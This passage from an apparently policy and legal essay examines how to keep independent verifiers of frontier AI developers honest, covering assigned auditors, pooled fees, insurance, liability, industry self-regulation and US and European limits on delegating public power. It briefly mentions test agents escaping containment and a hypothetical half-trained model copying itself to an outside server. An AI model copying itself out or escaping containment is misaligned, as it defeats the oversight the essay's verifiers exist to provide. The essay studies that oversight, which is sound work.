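Of these remedies, government assignment is the closest to the Gujarat experiment and the only one supported by a randomised trial. A developer that can't dismiss its verifier has much less influence over the result. The main weakness is that officials might assign a harsh verifier to a company they dislike or a friendly one to a favourite. A random draw prevents this, but it works better with dozens of auditors than with Connecticut's maximum of five IVOs. Some verifiers may also lack the skills or secure facilities to test a particular developer. A new verifier needs time to learn a developer's systems, so each assignment should probably last longer than a year, as Duflo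 and colleagues suggest for complex audits.

Pooled fees stop a client from rewarding a favourable report. They also remove the financial incentive to work hard, since a verifier earns the same fee for a superficial test as for a thorough one. Back-checks and bonuses for accuracy can restore that incentive, but only where a second team can establish the right answer. For a rare catastrophic risk, the second team may be unable to do so, and officials might end up rewarding verifiers for agreeing with one another. AI companies might also lobby whoever sets the fee to keep it too low for serious work.

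Pooling would achieve little without assignment, because developers could still pick the most lenient verifier. If verifiers were assigned but their fees were not fixed, a developer could still bargain over how much work to pay for. A legislature that adopted one of these measures would be wise to adopt both, along with the back-checks.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices and require fixes as a condition of cover. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO. Unlike an IVO, it would lose money if it underestimated the risk, because it would have to pay the claims. UL began this way in 1894, with backing from fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires.

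The state would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and it already has staff for both tasks. Insurance would also make more money available for injured people's claims, whereas Ball's safe harbour would block some of those claims. The two schemes don't combine well because an insurer has no reason to inspect for harms that nobody can sue over. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability.

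The main weakness of relying on insurers is that their payouts are capped, which gives them too little reason to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer's policy pays out at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be well worth it for the public but not for the insurer. Weil concedes that for such losses an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight for the extreme risks.

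He also argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests and guarding them against theft, would prevent many catastrophes too. This is plausible for a model that escapes, as OpenAI's test agents did, but less so for one that helps someone design a virus, because an insurer worried about fraud claims and data breaches might never test for that.

Insurers can be badly wrong even about losses they would have to pay. Before 2008 the insurance group AIG sold protection on tens of billions of dollars of securities built from mortgages. It had far more at stake than the rating agencies did, but it still misjudged the risk so badly that the government had to rescue it. AIG sold much of this protection through contracts that escaped normal insurance regulation, so stricter rules on reserves might have limited the damage. Weil's scheme therefore depends on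 public officials making insurers hold enough capital while times are good and premiums are falling.

### Liability, immunity and the FRONTIER Act's independence rules

A legislature could also let injured people sue a verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model. The verifier would then have a reason to be strict even if officials didn't notice its mistakes. But a testing firm with $50 million in assets can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, and would lose no more from it than from a $50 million one. Firms with more assets might refuse the work because they would have more to lose, leaving it to firms with few assets.

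Credit rating agencies show how quickly verifiers can withdraw. The 2010 reforms exposed the agencies to greater liability when issuers quoted their ratings in the official documents for a new security. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote them. Because the rules for many asset-backed securities required those documents to include ratings, new sales stalled, and within days SEC staff allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. The agencies avoided the new liability without changing how they rated securities.

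The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, does the opposite and gives IVOs broad immunity. Injured people and bereaved families could still sue over wilful misconduct, but they would need clear and convincing evidence, and they would have to defeat an early attempt to dismiss the case before they could demand the IVO's internal documents. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all.

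The bill relies instead on rules about independence. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and it loses the licence if a material change compromises that independence. It must report its sources of funding, and its lead assessor must certify that it has no conflicts of interest. Ball suggests similar limits, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the board.

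Such rules can stop an assessor from owning shares in the company she is assessing, but they do much less about her employer's need to be hired again by that company next year. For the separate annual audits of large developers, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. It doesn't state the same ban for IVOs, though the Under Secretary could add one by regulation. Even with that ban, a company could decline to rehire a verifier whose report it disliked.

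The bill lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. If officials regularly gave that job to a different IVO and chose at random which assessments to repeat, the repeats would closely resemble Gujarat's back-checks. Congress would still have to add assignment of IVOs and a common fund for their fees. The bill already forbids an IVO from knowingly misleading the government, and Congress could add fines for doing so while keeping the immunity for honest mistakes.

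## Whether self-regulation works without a government threat

Licensed verifiers, random assignment and emergency orders all need legislation and public staff. AI developers could instead write their own rules and check one another, as chemical companies and nuclear operators have tried to do. How well this works seems to depend on what companies expect government to do if self-regulation fails.

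In technical fields, politicians increasingly depend on companies' expertise. One claim is that companies govern themselves well when they expect the state to step in if they don't. It draws on the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's idea of negotiation in "the shadow of hierarchy", where the parties know that a higher authority can impose a decision if they can't agree. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) applied this idea to European industries.

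The claim that self-regulation needs a government threat is weaker than the claim that government must do the regulating. The threat could work even if officials never wrote a rule, as long as companies believed they would. That would suit AI, since a government may find it easier to threaten developers than to design good tests for their models. But a government that couldn't write a workable rule will struggle to make its threat credible. The European Commission's unused power to write its own AI specifications doesn't seem to have hurried the standards committees much.

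The threat also has to depend on what companies do, because a developer that expects a strict law regardless has little reason to spend money on avoiding one. Even a credible threat can be counterproductive. Niclas Meyer found this when he studied self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves the same goods by more than one means, such as ship and rail. Companies there found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible.

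Companies may need a threat even when all of them would gain from behaving well. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that one company's failure often costs its whole industry. Suppose ten developers share a reputation, and one of them could spend $50 million on a precaution that would save the ten an expected $200 million in lost business, split equally. Its own share of the saving would be only $20 million, so it would lose money by taking the precaution. If skipping the precaution also carried a 10% chance of a $500 million penalty, taking it would be worth $70 million to that developer, which is more than it would spend. With three developers instead of ten, each one's share would be about $67 million, and the precaution would be worth taking even without a penalty.

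### Chemical companies without an iron fist

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrusted or considered unsafe.

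The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules but had never done so.

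*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared programme members with the rest of the industry between 1987 and 1996. The study used the toxic emissions that federal law requires factories to report, weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared each factory with others of its size in the same line of business. The sample covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, 130 of which belonged to the programme in 1990.

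Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have claimed success. But only the non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test had few changes in membership to use because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more fully. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the question in 2013 and found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution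 than statistically similar plants outside the programme.

Federal and state agencies regulated chemical plants throughout Responsible Care, which people often cite as a case of self-regulation without government. Fear of more regulation helps explain why the industry started the programme, but it gave individual members much less reason to carry the programme out, because outsiders could not easily tell who was following the codes. A company could join, gain the protection of the shared name and change very little. King and Lenox suggest that such schemes may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate each company and impose penalties. They note that antitrust law often limits the penalties an association may impose on its own members.

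The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002, its representative Terry Yosie told Duke University's student newspaper that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped bring about reform. He concludes that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially.

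### Promises under inspection

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities that committed to policing themselves in this way. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), these facilities on average had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. The researchers found no such effect for facilities with a history of violations.

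In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied what made companies keep their promises to regulate themselves, using a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

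The result about explicit threats complicates the shadow of hierarchy argument. A company that makes a promise under an ultimatum may mainly want the ultimatum to go away, and the promise alone can achieve that. Regular inspection is different because the inspector will return and see whether anything has changed. Short and Toffel's own explanation is that enforcement can strengthen or weaken a company's sense that it ought to comply. But their study was observational, and companies chose whether to make the promise, so those that volunteered without pressure may have been more conscientious from the start.

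The earlier research found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that promised to police themselves. This is a natural reward, and perhaps a sensible one for a plant with a clean record. But a regulator that offers it to every plant that signs up may be removing the pressure that gives plants a reason to keep their promise.

### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is the best case for self-regulation in a dangerous industry. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit plants and review how they operate. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* describes a two-year cycle of reviews that covered 104 reactors at 66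 sites.

The industry helps write INPO's standards, but INPO has the final say. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take concerns about a badly performing company as far as the company's board, and pressure from INPO can lead to changes of leadership or even a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, but the industry strengthened that authority after a review by senior executives. INPO's reports are confidential, which makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but leaves the public unable to judge its work.

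Insurance reinforces the peer pressure, because INPO's ratings affect a plant's premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of government nuclear regulators, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every other reactor operator has to contribute. Devanney says the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring one another.

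They also believed that another accident anywhere could end the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the members' commitment to their recognition that one utility's actions affect them all. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, similarly concluded that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depends on its worst performers.

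INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator, though. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and fines their owners. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry had not set it up to replace the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO.

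The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates Rees's point. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and by early 1988 the company's chairman and president were leaving. The company could put up with INPO's criticism until it needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors.

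Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but its effect is hard to isolate. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. Inspections by both bodies have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining.

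Several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. If they obtain licences and insurance without joining, researchers will finally have non-members to study, which may allow a better test of self-regulation. INPO will also have less power over the companies that remain members.

### The conditions among frontier developers

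| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities around 2010 | About 180 in the association | A handful at the frontier |
| Competition between them | Little, since most had local monopolies | Considerable | Intense |
| Cost of one member's accident to the rest | High, partly because the law makes them contribute | Damage to a shared reputation | New regulation or lost trust, but perhaps also a rival's customers |
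| Outside checks on each company | INPO and NRC inspections | Public emissions data, but no required check on the codes | Evaluators whose access usually depends on the developer |
| Insurance | Ratings affect premiums | Not part of the programme | No general federal duty to insure |
| Public power to stop operations | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution law but not the codes | No licensing agency, though the government has used export control |

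Frontier developers are few enough to watch one another, and they have reason to fear a common disaster. A model that helped to cause an epidemic would probably bring harsh laws for every developer, including the careful ones. Smaller accidents may pull the other way. When one utility's reactor failed, a utility in another state couldn't win over its customers, whereas a developer can gain business when a rival has to withdraw a model. Nuclear operators could therefore share their mistakes more freely than AI companies can. (Competition law puts further limits on what rivals may tell each other.)

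The threat from government is real but poorly tied to whether developers follow private rules. The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic was not a response to a breach of any published private rule, so other developers could not conclude that following such rules would protect them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes a closer connection, since a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a civil penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is small for such a company.

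Gavoor argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for frontier developers, but still gives government a substantial role. Federal agencies could reinforce self-regulation by linking benchmarks to government purchasing, and legislators could later write the successful parts into law.

### What AI companies did with their promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled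 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. All 16 had described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

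A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise in private. It might have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, for example. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Some high scores are also weak evidence of compliance. The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, includes companies that got full marks because they didn't make models of that kind.

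Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The forum's six members at the time were also six of the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The study therefore can't separate the effect of membership from that of signing early, or from the fact that most of the members were rich companies under heavy public attention. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. In Responsible Care, dirtier companies were more likely to join, whereas here the better prepared ones seem to have signed first. Such differences in who joins can make a programme look worse or better than it is.

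The scores can't test the shadow of hierarchy directly either, because they have no baseline from before the promises. When companies signed, they said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The Biden administration issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a few weeks after the period the researchers examined. If someone scored the same companies again on the same 30 indicators, lower scores than in 2024 would be some evidence that the prospect of regulation had mattered.

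Later promises have had a mixed record too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish within another three months, but it took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

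Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, fit the kind of company that makes them, and let the public verify the results. A company could, for example, report after six months on what it had done about each promise. Such a report would take little effort and would have prevented much of the argument over Gemini.

### Whether customers and reputation can replace the threat

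Some private rules have changed whole industries with little help from government. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, traces most of the successes since the 1980s to large companies that can dictate terms to their suppliers. When newspapers reported that tuna boats were killing dolphins, Star-Kist, the world's largest processor, drew up a dolphin-safe standard with the campaign group Earth Island and stopped buying any other tuna. Its two main competitors followed almost immediately. Together the three had 84% of American canned tuna sales. Suppliers found it cheaper to apply the standard to their whole catch than to run two operations. By 2007 the fishing industry was killing about 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000.

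The US government backed the effort with diplomacy and an official standard of its own. But Maurer observes that the industry's practices don't seem to have changed after the World Trade Organization struck down the official standard in 2012. This is good evidence that buyers can sustain a demanding rule by themselves. After the mad cow disease scandals of the 1990s, European supermarkets also set food safety standards strict enough to drive many small farmers out of the market, and they persuaded the European Union that it didn't need formal regulation.

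The tuna case also weakens the argument that customers care only about risks to themselves, since nobody who ate the tuna was in danger. Shoppers cared because the harm was vivid and the rule was simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. A campaign against AI models that produce sexual images of children might succeed for the same reasons. It is harder to imagine a campaign about how many attempts an evaluator should make when testing a model's knowledge of viruses.

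In Maurer's cases, powerful companies also made their suppliers do most of the work. Star-Kist changed how fishermen caught tuna, and the supermarkets changed how farmers grew food. The frontier developers are the powerful companies in AI, and the costly rules would apply to their own research and products. Powerful buyers would have to impose those rules, perhaps a group of banks or hospital chains that refused to use untested models. The big cloud companies also have leverage because developers need their computers, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models themselves.

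Reputation can discipline a company only if people can tell it apart from its competitors. Chemical companies cared a great deal about public opinion, but their Responsible Care program still let weak performers hide among strong ones. King and Lenox could show this only because federal law required every large factory to report its emissions in a comparable form. Customers and insurers who wanted to reward careful AI developers would need similar information, such as the results of common tests and a record of serious incidents. A government could require developers to publish this information without threatening to shut down a model.

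## Limits on handing public power to private bodies

If published test results are not enough to discipline a careless developer, a legislature might give verifiers some of the state's power, such as the right to demand documents, refuse permission or stop a training run. In the United States, a constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving a private body governmental authority without supervising it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

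### From coal mines to racehorses

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives negotiate maximum hours and minimum wages that then bound everyone else in the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The judges were most troubled that the people making the rules competed with the people bound by them. A big producer could agree to a wage that its smaller rivals couldn't afford. An equivalent AI law would require every start-up to follow a testing programme costing $200 million a year that the three largest developers had agreed on.

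Congress tried again with a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers still had an interest in the outcome, but they now worked under a public body that set the prices.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the telephone companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set what each company pays. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court found it enough that the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". According to the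 Federalist Society, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine was viable as a separate constitutional principle.

Courts have also tested the doctrine on a body much more like an AI verifier, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. A 2020 statute put this private non-profit in charge of doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or modify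 the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have since considered the rule-writing part of the scheme have accepted it, as the law firm FBT Gibbons explains in *Off to the Races* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about enforcement. The Authority and its private partner can search barns, demand records, impose fines and sue, without asking the FTC first. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided on 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that these are government powers which the FTC doesn't control. In one example from the ruling, a veterinarian forgot that he had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators found them, and he got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The FTC can review such penalties afterwards, but they normally take effect at once. The judges reasoned that if a city let a club of car enthusiasts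 pull over speeding drivers and fine them, the club would be enforcing the speed limit, even if the mayor reviewed the fines later.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Tennessee, Ohio and Michigan, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can reconsider each penalty from scratch and could also make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it acts. The Fifth Circuit thinks such a rule would rewrite the statute. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) sides with the Sixth Circuit and gives the example of a jockey whom the Authority penalises for whipping a horse too often, after watching a video of the race. The FTC can watch the same video and reach its own decision, so in the government's view the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The example suits the government because the FTC can see the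 same evidence the Authority saw, but a trainer who wins an appeal against a suspension can't get back the races he missed while he was suspended.

The government and the Authority have asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, and the Congressional Research Service listed their petitions as pending on 8 September 2026. The Fifth Circuit has put its decision on hold, so the Authority still operates in Texas and Mississippi.

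A third appeals court focused on harm that later review can't repair. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that nearly all American brokers must join, tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review it, and would probably have put Alpine out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges let the rest of the proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA's other powers were lawful. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

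Under these cases, an arrangement is probably lawful anywhere in the country if a public official reviews the private body's decision, with power to change it, before it binds anyone. If the official reviews it only afterwards, the Fifth Circuit is likely to object and the Sixth Circuit may not, while the Washington court would probably ask whether the damage could be undone. *Carter Coal* raises a separate concern about self-interest. The horseracing Authority, which draws five of its nine board members from outside the industry, survived a challenge on that point. A verifier run by a developer's rivals would be harder to defend.

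### Three verifiers and a training run

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that went through the FRONTIER Act's procedures, now wants to train a much larger model, and Congress is choosing among three kinds of verifier.

The weakest kind of verifier only advises. It examines Larkfield's plans and recommends that a Commerce Department official refuse permission, and the official refuses. This arrangement is lawful under *Consumers' Research*, even if the official has followed all the verifier's previous recommendations and spent ten minutes on this one. Larkfield can still argue in court that the official's reasons make no sense, and the official can't defend the decision just by citing the verifier's recommendation.

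If the law requires a certificate, Larkfield can't legally train the model until a verifier approves it. If the verifier refuses, training stays illegal without any official having made a decision about Larkfield, so the scheme is open to legal challenge. It might survive, because the government already relies on private approval elsewhere. Federal workplace rules, for example, require certain electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised private laboratory. But those laboratories test against standards that the government has recognised, and a manufacturer can take its product to another laboratory. A verifier that set its own pass mark and had no competitors would have much more power. Congress could reduce the legal risk by treating a refusal as a recommendation and requiring an official to make the decision within, say, ten days.

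The third verifier can halt training by itself. If it sees the half-trained model trying to copy itself to an outside server, it can order Larkfield to stop, and continuing is an offence. The Fifth Circuit would almost certainly reject this power, since it objected even to a private body that could ask a judge for an injunction. The Sixth Circuit might let the statute stand and wait for Larkfield to challenge a particular stop. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a three-day pause that wasted some electricity would be easier to defend than one that ruined the company.

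This problem is easy to fix. The verifier could call a duty officer at the Commerce Department, who would have authority to issue the order within minutes. Larkfield could also give the verifier a stop button by contract, and the verifier would then be using Larkfield's own right to switch off its computers. That argument weakens if the law requires every developer to sign such a contract. People in horse racing must accept the Authority's rules before they can take part, but this did not save the Authority's powers in the Fifth Circuit.

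These limits apply to federal schemes, but states have their own versions, and the first laws on AI verifiers are state laws. In 1997, for instance, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a foundation of cotton growers that could charge other growers for a programme to eradicate the boll weevil. The court asked, among other things, whether a public agency could meaningfully review the foundation's actions, whether the people affected had a voice in it, and whether its members had a financial interest in the result. Connecticut's certificates would face little risk under such a test, because a court is free to give them no weight.

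### When constitutional rights bind a verifier

Even a verifier that was lawfully granted its power may not have to respect constitutional rights, because the US Constitution mostly restrains government. A private employer may dismiss someone for a political speech, and a private club needn't hold a hearing before it expels a member. Larkfield can bring a due process claim against a verifier only if the verifier counts as part of the government or the government is responsible for what the verifier did.

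The main test of whether a corporation is part of the government comes from a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, which had refused to display an artist's political advertisement. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for purposes of free speech because Congress had created it by statute, given it governmental goals, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A licensed testing company meets at most one of these three conditions. The Fifth Circuit held that even the horseracing Authority is private under this test.

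A private company can still become a "state actor" for a particular task if it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, if the government compels its decision, or if the two act together. Courts interpret the first category narrowly. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a non-profit running New York's public-access television channels was not a state actor, although the city had chosen it and state law regulated it. A licence to test AI models is also unlikely to be enough to make a company a state actor.

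Searches might be different. In 1989 the Court ruled that drug tests private railways gave their crews were government searches, because federal regulations required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. If a statute requires an AI verifier to copy Larkfield's internal messages and pass them to the Commerce Department, a court could apply the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The verifier still wouldn't necessarily have to respect every other constitutional right. Courts have generally let FINRA punish brokers who refuse to answer its questions, even though the government could not force them to incriminate themselves.

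The two doctrines treat government control of a private body's board differently. The FCC's power to appoint the subsidy administrator's board helped show that the administrator was subordinate to a public agency. But if Congress created an AI verifier and gave officials permanent power to choose most of its directors, the verifier could become part of the government. Constitutional rights would then bind it, and its senior staff might need to be appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. A legislature that wants its verifiers to stay private should require notice, reasons and appeals in the statute, because the Constitution may not require them.

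### The European rule on discretion

Under European law, the limits depend on how much judgement the outside body has to exercise. In the 1950s the High Authority, the predecessor of the European Commission, put two bodies set up under Belgian private law in charge of a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levy it had to pay, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958. The High Authority had given the two bodies more freedom than it had itself, since they did not have to give reasons or publish the data behind their decisions.

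The court also ruled more generally that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the delegate would then be making policy choices that the treaties entrusted to the institution. In 2014 the court was less strict with the EU's own agencies and let the European financial markets regulator ban certain trades in an emergency. It stressed that legislation set out when the regulator could act and that judges could review its decisions.

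The American and European rules can lead to opposite results. Suppose a private verifier decides how many deaths a model may be expected to cause, and an official signs the decision without reading it. In America the signature probably makes this lawful, but a European court applying *Meroni* would look at who actually made the decision. Now suppose a private laboratory issues binding certificates by comparing a measurement with a number in the law. This might satisfy *Meroni*, because the laboratory has almost no discretion, but might still be found unlawful in the Fifth Circuit.

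The European rule is better for detecting a transfer of power, but courts can apply the American rule more easily. Under either rule, the official who keeps the final decision may not know enough to make it.

### Decisions that may need a public author

Some political philosophers hold that a private body can lack the authority to make a decision even if it is competent, honest and properly supervised. Chiara Cordelli argues this in *The Privatized State* (2020), building on Immanuel Kant's account of why people need a state. Without one, everybody has to rely on their own view of what belongs to whom. A neighbour may decide fairly where the boundary between two gardens runs, but he has no right to impose his decision on the person next door. A legitimate state solves this problem by making such decisions in everyone's name.

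Cordelli argues that giving discretion to private agents again subjects citizens to somebody else's private judgement. Contracts and statutes are never complete, so whoever applies them has to fill the gaps and thereby changes what other people may do or receive. Authorisation by the legislature is not enough to solve this. The person deciding must also act within an organisation that can speak for the public, with common rules, supervision and a duty to reason from a standpoint that citizens share. The objection becomes stronger the more discretion a task involves.

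Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two Israeli legal theorists, reach a similar conclusion by another route, in articles from 2013 onwards and in their book *Reclaiming the Public* (2024). They argue that some acts have their meaning only if the state performs them. A criminal sentence, for example, expresses the community's condemnation, which a company that locks somebody up for a fee can't do. In their view, an official can act for the state because she takes part in a continuing practice in which elected politicians can guide and correct her, and she defers to their view of the public interest. A contractor remains outside that practice, even if it carries out every clause of its contract.

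Israel's Supreme Court came close to this position in 2009, when it struck down a law allowing a private company to run a prison. The judges held that giving a profit-making company the power to imprison people in itself violated the prisoners' liberty and dignity, however the company might treat them.

The argument applies more easily to some parts of an AI verifier's work than to others. A verifier doesn't impose its will on anyone by measuring how often a model completes a cyberattack, just as a private laboratory doesn't when it analyses blood for a court. But it would impose its will by deciding what chance of an epidemic the public must accept, because people can't opt out of that risk, and many will never have used the model.

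Hadfield and Freedman agree that the trade-off between innovation and safety is a political decision, but believe that delegating to private bodies is legitimate if the government can grant and withdraw their licences. This is a good answer if the legislature has chosen the outcome. For example, a verifier told to keep losses from AI-assisted fraud below $1 billion a year has a public goal to meet. If the law tells it only to keep risk "acceptable", officials who license the verifier are trusting it to make a choice that the public hasn't made.

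Another reply is that government also consists of people who delegate to one another. Voters elect a president, who appoints a secretary, who relies on civil servants. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh argues that public employees and contractors are both private individuals whom the state pays to do a job, so it is hard to see why only one of them can act in its name. Governments do control them differently, however. A minister can usually redirect an official the same day, whereas changing a contractor's duties may require a new contract. An official also has one employer, while an AI verifier has other clients to consider. But these are differences of degree. A verifier that is assigned at random, paid a fixed fee and required to publish its reasoning might be easier for the public to control than a government office that works in secret. A bureaucracy whose officials do as they please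 also fails Cordelli's own standard.

The most direct reply is that results matter more than who produces them. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. If a private verifier prevented an epidemic that a government agency would have missed, the people it saved would have little reason to care that the verifier was private. If the agency had missed the epidemic, I would not expect its victims to be consoled that the agency was properly constituted.

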